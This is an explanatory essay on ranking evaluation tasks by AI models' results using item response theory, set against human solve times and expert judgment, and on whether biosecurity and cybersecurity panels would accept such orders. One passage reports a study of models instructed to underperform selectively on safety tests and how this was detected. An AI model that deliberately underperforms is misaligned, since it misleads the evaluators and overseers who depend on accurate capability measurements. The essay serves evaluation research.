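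Stone's method makes almost no use of the difficulty order. Panelists sort items into those that are essential for a passing examinee and those that are not, and the sorting need not agree with the empirical order. The cut score is the average location of the essential items. If the South Carolina panelist called pages 1 to 16 essential except for page 7, that omission would change the cut score by less than 0.04 logits, compared with 0.42 under the first-no rule. But the standard may be lower than she expects. The average lies well below the hardest essential item, so a pupil who only just passes has less than an even chance of correctly answering each essential item harder than the average.

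## How tasks are ordered by AI models' results, and how far that order matches human judgment

In every panel so far, the disputed order came from human examinees' results. Researchers who evaluate AI systems now rank tasks with the same statistics, using AI models as the test takers. The resulting order could determine how items are arranged in a booklet, as pupils' results do, and experts could object to it for the same reasons. But AI models differ from pupils in ways that affect what an item's place in the order means.

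### From a grid of results to an order

Ordering tasks by AI models' results starts with a grid that has a row for each test taker and a column for each task. A cell holds 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and nothing if the test taker did not attempt the task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled a grid of 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which cover coding, mathematics, web navigation and other work. An agent here is an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools such as a command line. The 415,470 recorded outcomes fill at most 16% of the cells.

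The Rasch model jointly estimates an ability for every agent and a difficulty for every task. The estimates are the values that best explain the recorded results. Adding the same number to all abilities and difficulties would not change any probability, so Krsteski and Meyer fixed the scale by centering the abilities at zero.

The main reason to fit a model instead of counting successes is that some agents are never run on some tasks. Suppose strong agents have an ability of 1 logit and weak ones −1. Evaluators run task X only on strong agents and task Y on equal numbers of strong and weak agents, and half the agents succeed on each task. The Rasch model puts X at a difficulty of 1 and Y at 0, because at a difficulty of 0, 73% of the strong agents and 27% of the weak ones would succeed, which averages to half.

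The estimated order of difficulty can stay nearly the same when many results are missing. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted the two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks, which covered 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task. When they deleted half of those results at random and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. However, random deletion thins out the evidence evenly, so this test does not show what would happen if evaluators left out all of one company's models, or every model from the past year.

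Deciding whether to let discrimination vary is harder with AI models than with pupils. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted several IRT models to the results of up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the Rasch model on all eight. With that much variation, the choice of response probability can change the order of tasks considerably.

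There are often too few AI models to estimate discrimination well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked those items in the other half. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values. BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, favored the Rasch model on seven of the eight benchmarks, but the researchers used the two-parameter model.

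If every AI model solves a task, or none does, the results show only that the task is within the weakest model's ability or beyond the strongest's. They therefore cannot be used to rank unsolved tasks against one another, even if experts think some are far harder than others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items that all or none of the models solved, and Liu and colleagues left out the tasks in one benchmark that no model had solved.

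### AI models as a calibration population

IRT assumes that, once it has allowed for ability, one test taker's result on a task gives no information about another's. AI models fit this assumption poorly because developers release the same model in several sizes and versions and train on overlapping text. Alibaba developed 36 of the 192 models in the safety study. If one version of a model fails a task for some odd reason, the other versions will probably fail too, and IRT counts each failure as separate evidence that the task is hard.

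The formula for panelists who sit at the same table can roughly estimate how much precision is lost when related models make similar errors. If the 192 models form families of six, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability, the models provide about as much information as 55 unrelated ones. The standard error of a task's Rasch difficulty would then be at least 0.27 logits, compared with 0.055 for the 1,300 candidates in AQA's first trial. With a standard error of 0.27, two neighboring tasks 0.08 logits apart would appear in the wrong order about 42% of the time.

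The tools available to agents also affect how hard a task looks. Krsteski and Meyer's 497 agents combine 216 AI models with 90 scaffolds. If a task requires a web browser and few of the agents that attempted it had one, it will look hard. The Rasch model uses only one number for the agent and one for the task, so its difficulty estimates don't separate a missing tool from a difficult problem.

A task can also look easy because AI models saw its solution during training, or hard because it is faulty. Krsteski and Meyer give an example of each from a software benchmark that OpenAI had audited. Agents succeeded 72% of the time on a task that the audit discussed as a case of contamination (solutions leaking into training data), and 9% of the time on a task whose description left out necessary information. The audit found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that AI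 models often failed. An expert who objects that one of these tasks is not really hard would often have a good case, and a better one than most panelists who dispute a well-calibrated school test.

The order may also change as developers release new AI models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 language models and found that the models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and quantitative problems. Suppose one task depends on knowledge and another on reasoning, with these invented success rates.

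| Calibration population | Knowledge task | Reasoning task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary models | 60% | 30% |
| Reasoning models | 65% | 85% |
| 80% ordinary, 20% reasoning | 61% | 41% |
| 20% ordinary, 80% reasoning | 64% | 74% |

The reasoning task is harder than the other task when the set contains mostly ordinary models, and easier when it contains mostly reasoning models. The same effect occurred with the two school districts that taught different topics, except that the population of AI models can change completely within a year or two.

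One check suggests that the broad difficulty order also holds for newer models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to public leaderboard results on six sets of questions, with between 4,354 and 5,870 language models for each set. They divided each set into ten bins by difficulty and tested newer models not used in the fit. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. In the largest set a bin holds about 1,200 questions, so neighboring questions could change places without affecting this result.

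### Comparison with existing difficulty labels

Kordi and colleagues also compared their order with difficulty measures that researchers usually take from people or from the questions themselves, such as the school grade a question was meant for, the number of reasoning steps in its solution and the length of its answer. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they also had experts' ratings of each question as easy, medium or hard. The table gives the two highest rank correlations and some of the lowest.

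| Questions | Measure | Correlation with model-derived difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

On the ARC questions, the correlations with all the measures, including the experts' ratings, were positive but weak. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

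The conclusion is sound for people's opinions, but it does not show that AI models and people fail at different questions, because none of the measures is based on how often pupils answered correctly. Bejar found that experts predict pupils' results poorly, so their labels would probably match a model-derived order badly even if exactly the same questions were hard for AI models and pupils. Answer length, which gave both the best and the worst figures in the table, is not a human judgment of difficulty.

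### Human completion time

Timing people at work gives a better basis for comparison than asking what they think, because it records what they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful ones as the length of each task. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

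For each AI model, they then fitted a logistic curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for the task. The value h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the two-parameter model, but people's times fix the difficulties in advance and the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the task. METR's order is therefore a human order on which evaluators place AI models, and adding new models cannot change it.

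To test how well the human order matches the AI models' results, Kwa and colleagues compared the logarithm of human time with the average success rate of all the AI models on each task. Liu and colleagues derived difficulties from AI models' results alone, then compared them with METR's human times. They repeated the comparison on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, using the time the first human team took to solve each one. Krsteski and Meyer did the same for the 1,676 of their tasks that had human times.

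| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa and colleagues, METR's tasks | 0.91 | 14% |
| Liu and colleagues, METR's tasks | 0.90 | 14% |
| Liu and colleagues, Cybench | 0.67 | 27% |
| Krsteski and Meyer, several benchmarks | 0.42 | 36% |

The first three correlations are square roots of the reported R² values (0.83, 0.81 and 0.45), ignoring the sign. The last column is approximate and assumes normal distributions, as did the earlier estimate that Goodwin's experts would reverse about 31% of pairs.

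The first two rows are not independent confirmation, because both use METR's tasks and METR's human times. Both results also depend heavily on the wide range of task lengths. Ordering a one-second task before an eight-hour one is easy, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between their tasks under a minute and the rest. If the scatter stayed the same but the spread of log times were half as wide, an R² of 0.83 would fall to about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it would be about 0.23, and roughly a third of pairs would be in opposite order. A Bookmark panel argues about items that are close together, where human time is a much weaker guide than an R² of 0.83 suggests.

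Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and that an easy or hard batch of tasks shifts the estimates for all the models together. In one of their examples, the people who maintained a piece of software took less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten program files, but AI models failed the task in all 30 runs.

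The same example shows that the time people need also depends on who does the work. An outside contractor needed 93 minutes for those comments, and contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same jobs. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The contractors struggled because they did not know the tools, while the AI models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the software. Two groups can therefore agree on the order of tasks but find them hard for different reasons.

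METR's measure has become less reliable as AI models have improved. Most tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that METR often guessed the human times for its longest tasks instead of measuring them. At the time, one AI model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

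In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities METR tests were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update to METR's plot adds tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original set. Because these times are estimates, the order of METR's hardest tasks depends partly on judgment and has the same weaknesses as other judged orders.

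Time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for some work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that need not take long. Such work is hard because it requires judgment, which completion time does not measure.

### Guessing difficulty from the task alone

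Panelists who dispute the order have usually read the task but not seen anyone attempt it. Krsteski and Meyer tested how much such a reading can reveal about difficulty, using software instead of panelists. A language model read each task and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then ran that text through five smaller language models and measured how uncertain the models were about each next word. A regression combined these measures with others, such as the length of the task description, to predict the difficulty implied by the agents' results.

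The regression's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured difficulty when it had been trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when the benchmark was not in its training data. Description length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. In a variant of the test, the regression put 68% of pairs from the same benchmark in the right order, or 60% when the benchmark was not in its training data, compared with 50% for guessing. At best, then, it reversed 32% of pairs, almost exactly the share that Goodwin's experts reversed, though the tasks and test takers were entirely different.

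Krsteski and Meyer suggest using large gaps between predicted and measured difficulty to find faulty or leaked tasks. The gap was 1.41 standard deviations for the task with missing information and −0.56 for the leaked one. Because the predictions are imprecise, the typical gap is about 0.9, so only the first task would stand out.

Language models that rate difficulty directly make a mistake that human experts also make. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked several models to label items from a large reading and writing test. All had trouble with the hard items, and GPT 5.4, the most advanced, tended to underestimate how hard items were for examinees. Liu and colleagues had two leading language models estimate how long people would need for a task. On Cybench, the estimates put the challenges in roughly the right order but were consistently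 too long. Estimates for a software benchmark were bunched too closely to separate short tasks from long ones.

The order in which a judge sees two items can also affect their judgment. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) controls for this by having seven language models compare pairs of exam questions in both orders. Organizers could do the same with human panelists who rank tasks blind.

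### Rating tasks by written rubrics

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating tasks without using test takers' results or overall impressions of difficulty. Each rubric covers one kind of demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and describes levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions for each level. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

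Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 is conventionally considered good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the levels they settled on averaged 0.86. As with Bejar's experts, agreement alone does not make ratings accurate, and the stronger evidence is that the rubric levels track success. Of 3,785 questions that mainly required natural science, the language model Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% correctly overall but fewer than 40% of those at level 5. The levels also predicted success on new benchmarks better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried.

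A rubric level does not change when a new AI model appears, which is its main advantage over a difficulty calculated from models' results. An expert who disagrees with a level can also point to the sentence in the rubric that GPT-4o misapplied. One of the 18 scales is based on human time, and it rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

A Bookmark panel needs tasks in a single order of difficulty, but each task gets 18 separate levels. If task A demands level 4 in logic and level 1 in science, and task B demands the reverse, A will be easier for an AI model that is strong in logic and B for one that is strong in science. Anyone making a single booklet has to decide how to weigh the demands, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

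### Safety benchmarks and the limits of one scale

IRT can run into the same problem, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found with their safety benchmarks. These contain 5,255 items that test whether AI models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that only look dangerous, and tell the truth. When they estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variance in these estimates. Three abilities explained 77%, namely strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

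AI models' ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with their ability on a test of answering harmless ones, because models that refuse readily do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. If an evaluator put all these items on one scale, an item's position would have no clear meaning. Fitting one scale works much better within a single benchmark, and on several benchmarks about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the full ranking of AI models.

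In tests of refusal, a harmful request counts as difficult if most AI models answer it and easy if most refuse it. The resulting order doesn't measure how hard the harmful task would be to carry out, and an expert who read it that way would find it badly wrong.

Scoring adds noise that the fit does not separate from difficulty. On one benchmark, the fit improved with a third parameter that allows even the least safe models some chance of passing, possibly because the automated judge was lenient on some items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per AI model and item. When they collected some answers again, an AI model's score typically changed on 2.8% of items in one benchmark and on 25% in another, where the judge scored answers by their similarity to reference answers.

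## Whether biosecurity and cybersecurity experts would accept a model-derived order

No published study appears to have given a Bookmark panel hazardous tasks in a model-derived order. Published ways of setting a danger threshold don't ask experts to work through ordered tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, includes sample wording in which a hypothetical panel of eight biosecurity experts agrees over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and a higher one highly concerning. The panel members set a percentage without arranging any tasks, so they would have no order to dispute.

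Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method that uses no panel. The company, which tests AI models' hacking skills, groups tasks by difficulty, plots a model's success rate at each level, and finds the level at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. That rate serves as a response probability, and someone has to choose it. In the Rasch model, a system succeeds 10% of the time on tasks 2.2 logits above its ability and two-thirds of the time on tasks 0.7 logits below it, so switching from one rate to the other changes the system's level by 2.9 logits.

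The evidence below is indirect. It comes from experts who saw hacking tasks ordered by human solve time, from hacking competitions, and from experts who predicted how well AI models or novices would do in biology.

### Five hacking tasks in order

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, came closest to running such a panel. In a two-hour online workshop, they showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Liu and colleagues also used. The tasks ranged from easy to hard by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in competition. For each task, the experts read a summary and estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. The researchers gave them a baseline probability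 of 25% for a group without AI. Panelists estimated alone, discussed the task in one of two groups, and estimated again.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, and several of those dropped out or misread the question. The appendix gives estimates from five panelists for all five tasks. The table shows their final estimates.

| First solve time | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
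| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 36.0% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35.4% |
| 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 48.2% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% | 58.2% |

Two of the five panelists gave the 123-minute task a lower probability than the 42-minute task, both before and after discussion. A third ended with the same probability for both. The average was slightly lower for the 123-minute task, even though the fastest team had taken about three times as long to solve it. Panelist A1 thought the longer task was more tedious but needed less creativity, and A3 worried that solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. Panelists using the Bookmark method, whose booklet orders items by measured difficulty, might raise similar objections.

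Only 2 of the 50 pairs in the table are in the opposite order to the solve times, and one is tied. These counts overstate the agreement because the tasks were few and mostly far apart, and some participants said that seeing them in order of solve time inclined them to raise the probability each time. The experts were also judging how much each task would help an attacker, which may differ from how hard it is.

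The larger disagreement was about what the tasks meant. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware development, which involves many connected problems. If the organizers had asked for the first task at which the criminals' chance of success reaches 50%, all three panelists in group A would have marked the 244-minute task, and neither panelist in group B would have marked any. So experts who accept the order of the tasks could still place their bookmarks far apart.

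### What competitions reveal about difficulty

Murray and colleagues chose first solve time partly because AI models rarely solve a slow task while failing faster ones. The two 2024 evaluations they cite broadly fit this pattern. In the first, most models solved some tasks with times below 11 minutes, and none solved a slower one. In the second, each of five models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with times up to 32 minutes, but the models solved only a few slower tasks, and less reliably. Liu and colleagues' later comparison on Cybench implies that human times and AI models' results put about 27% of task pairs in opposite order, so a panel could still dispute the order of many pairs.

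A large competition in 2025 offers a small check on whether the tasks hardest for humans are also hard for a model. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes a 48-hour event on industrial control systems with more than 1,000 teams. The top three human teams solved 33 of the 34 tasks, including a 1,000-point task that no other team solved. One of the 600-point tasks remained unsolved. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which covers the same AI agent as the first paper, reports that the agent failed on both tasks. The agent's developers wrote both papers, but they had no reason to invent its failures. The agreement between the human and agent results is still weak evidence, because the agent stopped after 24 hours and the human teams continued.

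If the organizers set points by expected difficulty, they judged the 1,000-point task harder than the 600-point one, but the 600-point task proved harder for humans. Even people who write hacking tasks can misjudge their order of difficulty, as AQA's item writers did with exam questions.

First solve times record only the fastest team's time, and a typical expert may need far longer, as Peters (2025) acknowledges in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Ranking tasks by first solve time can therefore reverse their order of difficulty for typical teams. Suppose 100 teams attempt two tasks. Task X takes a typical team 100 minutes, and the times vary little. Task Y takes a typical team 200 minutes, but the times vary widely because the task depends on specialist knowledge. If the times are lognormal, with standard deviations of 0.3 for X and 1.0 for Y on the natural log scale,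 the fastest team will need about 47 minutes for X and 16 minutes for Y. An expert who calls Y harder is right about typical teams, but first solve times would rank Y as easier.

Timing individual professionals avoids this problem. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that drew on ten security professionals. The study found that the best AI models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take human experts about three hours, up from 30 seconds in 2019. But such timings are scarce for the hardest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more for its longest estimates. It describes human timings as imperfect but more objective than the alternatives.

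A different problem with a model-derived order is that it may not separate the hardest tasks well. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a task distinguishes best between AI models when its difficulty is close to that of the hardest work the leading models can do. That level rises quickly. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the company's hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. In mid-2025, an organizer would have had almost no successes to use in ranking those tasks. Keeping older models in the calibration population helps once newer models succeed, but tasks that went from unsolved to solved within the same few months will still have similar measured difficulties.

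The limit evaluators set on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) also affects the order. The UK AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it says lowers success rates, but it has allowed up to 100 million in another experiment. A long but straightforward task might look hard under the first limit and easy under the second.

### What biosecurity experts expected

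Experts predicted the results of one large laboratory trial, and their errors suggest how they might order biological tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks related to making viruses. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those with AI models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

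Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast these figures before the results came out, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
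| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, but Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy because there were only 17 virologists. The forecasts show that experts misjudged how hard the work was overall, but they do not show whether experts had the tasks in the wrong order.

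Hong and colleagues report that experts expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on skills people usually learn beside a mentor, such as keeping samples sterile and recognizing healthy cells by eye. But 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded at it. DNA assembly and virus production were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An expert panel would therefore probably have placed cell culture later in a booklet than the novices' results would. The trial's order is uncertain, however, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production.

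Experts have also underestimated AI models working alone. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but one of OpenAI's models had done it by April 2025. The forecasters in the laboratory trial made the opposite error, expecting bench work to be easier for AI-assisted novices than it was. The two studies involved different people and questions, but together they suggest that experts would misplace whole types of task as well as neighboring items.

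### Reasons to reject a model-derived order

A biologist could reasonably object that AI models cannot take the practical part of the test, such as keeping a dish of cells sterile by hand. A model-derived order therefore covers only written and computer-based work. A question about a laboratory procedure may be easy for a model even though most novices would fail at the procedure itself. Hong and colleagues conclude that results on written benchmarks may overstate how much AI models help in the laboratory.

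AI models also fail for reasons that an expert would not count as difficulty, such as refusing a request because it looks dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored a model's refusal as zero on one virology benchmark. If evaluators score refusals this way when ordering tasks, a simple but alarming task can end up near the back of the booklet, and an expert who calls it misplaced will be correct. Organizers could avoid this by using versions of the models without safety restrictions, as Hong and colleagues did for their participants.

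A model might also perform badly on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed AI models to be unusually cautious on safety tests, sometimes only on certain items. They then looked for models that failed items they should have passed and passed items they should have failed. This method caught at least 80% of the selective cases, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Selective underperformance is more harmful to a model-derived order because it makes one kind of task look harder than it is, whereas doing equally badly on everything lowers the model's ability estimate.

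Experts on misuse might also ask for whom difficulty should be measured. If the worry is a novice who uses an AI model, the order should come from novices working with models, and it can differ from the order for other groups. Zhang and colleagues compared people without scientific training who could use several AI models with experts who could use only the internet. The table gives the average share of questions that each group answered correctly on three multiple-choice tests.

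| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% |

The molecular biology test was the easiest of the three for experts and the hardest for novices with AI models. Some of the gaps between tests are small and only ten novices took the written tests, but the reversal between pathogens and molecular biology is substantial for the novices. The best model by itself scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice as much as the novices with models. Zhang and colleagues think the participants did not get the most out of the AI models. An order derived from models alone would therefore leave out the difficulty of asking the right question and recognizing a good answer.

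This objection may weaken as AI models need less guidance. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025, both novices and technically skilled people struggled with harder hacking challenges, even with a chatbot's help and eight hours. With 2026's agents, people without expertise could solve all of them. If the user contributes little, the difficulty order for novices with AI models should approach the order for the models alone.

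Experts could also object to the order because they are thinking about danger rather than difficulty. One panelist in Murray and colleagues' group B wrote, after a discussion, that they should focus less on "is this a hard task" and more on whether it resembled a real network. That focus is sensible when the question is about risk, but in a Bookmark session it would lead the panelist to call a hard but harmless puzzle misplaced.

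Researchers' methods can confuse how difficult a task is with how much it helps attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) replaces the human panel with a language model that plays various cybersecurity experts. One check on its estimates is whether the estimated help an AI model gives attackers rises with the difficulty of the tasks the model can solve. But a panelist could reasonably judge that an easier, more common kind of task helps attackers more, and that panelist's estimates would fail the check.

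The difficulty of a whole operation may also differ from that of its parts. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a scoring system for complete attack scenarios, since sustaining an intrusion from start to finish requires abilities that isolated tasks don't measure. Experts like those in group B might accept the order of each individual task and still reject the booklet as a guide to danger.

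Secrecy could make all these objections harder to resolve. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures but keeping test items in a protected pool, because items lose their value once developers can train models on them. Hazardous tasks also need protection because publishing them could help an attacker. But a panelist who sees only the label "vulnerability discovery" can't judge whether a task is in the right place, so few objections from such a panel would be little evidence that it accepts the order.

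Organizers could let panelists with security clearance read the full tasks in a secure room, but this would narrow the choice of panelists, perhaps to people with similar training from a few institutions. The road transport experts in Curcin and colleagues' study agreed closely with one another and were mostly wrong about what candidates found hard, so a small, like-minded panel might also agree on the wrong order.

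### Reasons to accept it

Panels have usually been able to work with an order they did not choose. In the Alaska survey, only 15% of panelists disagreed with the item order. But those teachers knew the order came from pupils much like their own, while a security expert may doubt that AI models resemble the attacker they have in mind. The Alaska figure is therefore better evidence that panelists accept measured results in general than that security experts would accept a model-derived order.

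In a hacking task, a team or an AI model either finds the hidden answer or doesn't, so experts have little room to dispute the scores. They could still dispute the difficulty order, as first solve times show, but an organizer could answer many objections by checking the solve records. If an expert says that a task is tedious but easy, the organizer can check how many teams solved it and how long they took.

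Taking the test might also make experts more cautious about their own judgment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites a benchmark on finding errors in laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 38.4% and the best AI model scored 45.1%. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' comparison answered fewer than a quarter of the virology questions correctly. A Bookmark panelist who has just got most of a test wrong may hesitate to insist that an item is easy. Some will instead decide that the questions are badly written, so a facilitator would need to have the answers and their justification ready.

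The best evidence that experts would defer to measurement comes from Parry and colleagues, who surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after they had learned the trial's results. The group had originally forecast that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the three core tasks in 2025. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was 7%, with the middle half between 6% and 7.5%, so they had almost completely adopted the measured result.

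They were much less willing to change their minds about danger. After seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is reasonable, because the trial measured the difficulty of the tasks directly and the danger only indirectly. The result suggests that facilitators will find it easier to settle disputes about difficulty than disputes about danger, if they can tell which kind the panel is having.

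The survey is limited evidence about a Bookmark panel for two reasons. The forecasters saw one another's predictions as well as the results, and either could have made their forecasts converge. They also deferred to results from people doing real laboratory work, which an expert may trust more than results from AI models answering questions.

On this evidence, cybersecurity experts would probably accept most of a model-derived order of hacking tasks, because the tasks have clear outcomes and the order overlaps considerably with human solve times. They would have good reason to contest the placement of the hardest tasks, which have the least data, and of any tasks that models refused. Biosecurity experts would have a stronger case for rejecting the order, because AI models cannot do the practical work and the available orders for experts, novices and models differ. In both fields, experts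 might accept the order and still disagree widely about where to place the bookmark.

### A study with two orders

An experiment could test these predictions by giving different panels the same tasks in different orders. Cybersecurity is the better field to start with, because researchers can measure both professionals' solve times and AI models' results on the same tasks. The numbers below are invented.

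The researchers choose 40 tasks and build two booklets, one ordered by the typical time professionals need and the other by difficulty estimates from a Rasch model fitted to AI models' results. They recruit 60 security experts who can read the tasks in full and describe to them a borderline system, an AI model only just capable enough to need extra safeguards. They also tell every panelist to imagine the system working without human help, so that nobody pictures a novice using a chatbot.

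Before seeing either booklet, each expert ranks a sample of 20 tasks by how hard they would be for such a system. Suppose the human-derived and model-derived orders disagree on 51 of the 190 pairs of tasks, or 27%, as in the Cybench comparison. Suppose also that the average expert agrees with the human-derived order on 35 of those 51 pairs and with the model-derived order on the other 16, and contradicts both orders on 36 of the remaining 139. The expert's ranking then reverses 52 pairs of the human-derived order and 71 of the model-derived order, which gives taus of 0.45 and 0.25.

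The researchers then randomly divide the experts into 12 tables of five. Six tables receive the human-derived booklet and six receive the model-derived one. At first, facilitators say only that the order comes from measured results. Each panelist privately flags the tasks that seem out of place and sets a first bookmark. The facilitators then reveal whether the results came from humans or models. Panelists flag tasks again, discuss their bookmarks at their tables, and place final ones. All facilitators give the same instructions on how to handle a task that seems out of place.

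The cut scores from the two booklets are in different units (minutes of human time and logits), so to compare them, the researchers convert each to the number of the 40 tasks that a system exactly at the cut would be expected to solve.

| Measure | Human-derived order | Model-derived order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks flagged per panelist, source unknown | 4 | 7 |
| Tasks flagged per panelist, source revealed | 4 | 9 |
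| Standard deviation of first cut scores | 4.0 tasks | 5.5 tasks |
| Average final cut score | 22 tasks | 18 tasks |

In this invented result, experts dispute the model-derived order more even when they don't know its source, so some of their objections must be about the tasks. They raise two more flags after learning the source, which shows that they also distrust it. If the number of flags had been the same in both groups despite the different taus, that would have meant the experts were deferring to whichever order they saw.

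The lower cut score is consistent with panelists stopping at the first "no" and seeing more tasks out of place. If final cut scores have a standard deviation of 5 tasks and a correlation of 0.25 within tables, the standard error is about 1.3 tasks for each group's average and about 1.8 for the difference between groups. A difference of 4 tasks would be just over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The study could easily miss an effect half as large.

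The difference in spread is harder to test. The variance of the first cut scores is 1.9 times as large with the model-derived order, but with 30 experts in each group the ratio would have to exceed about 2.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers would need roughly 80 experts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table, which may be more than they can get cleared to read the tasks.

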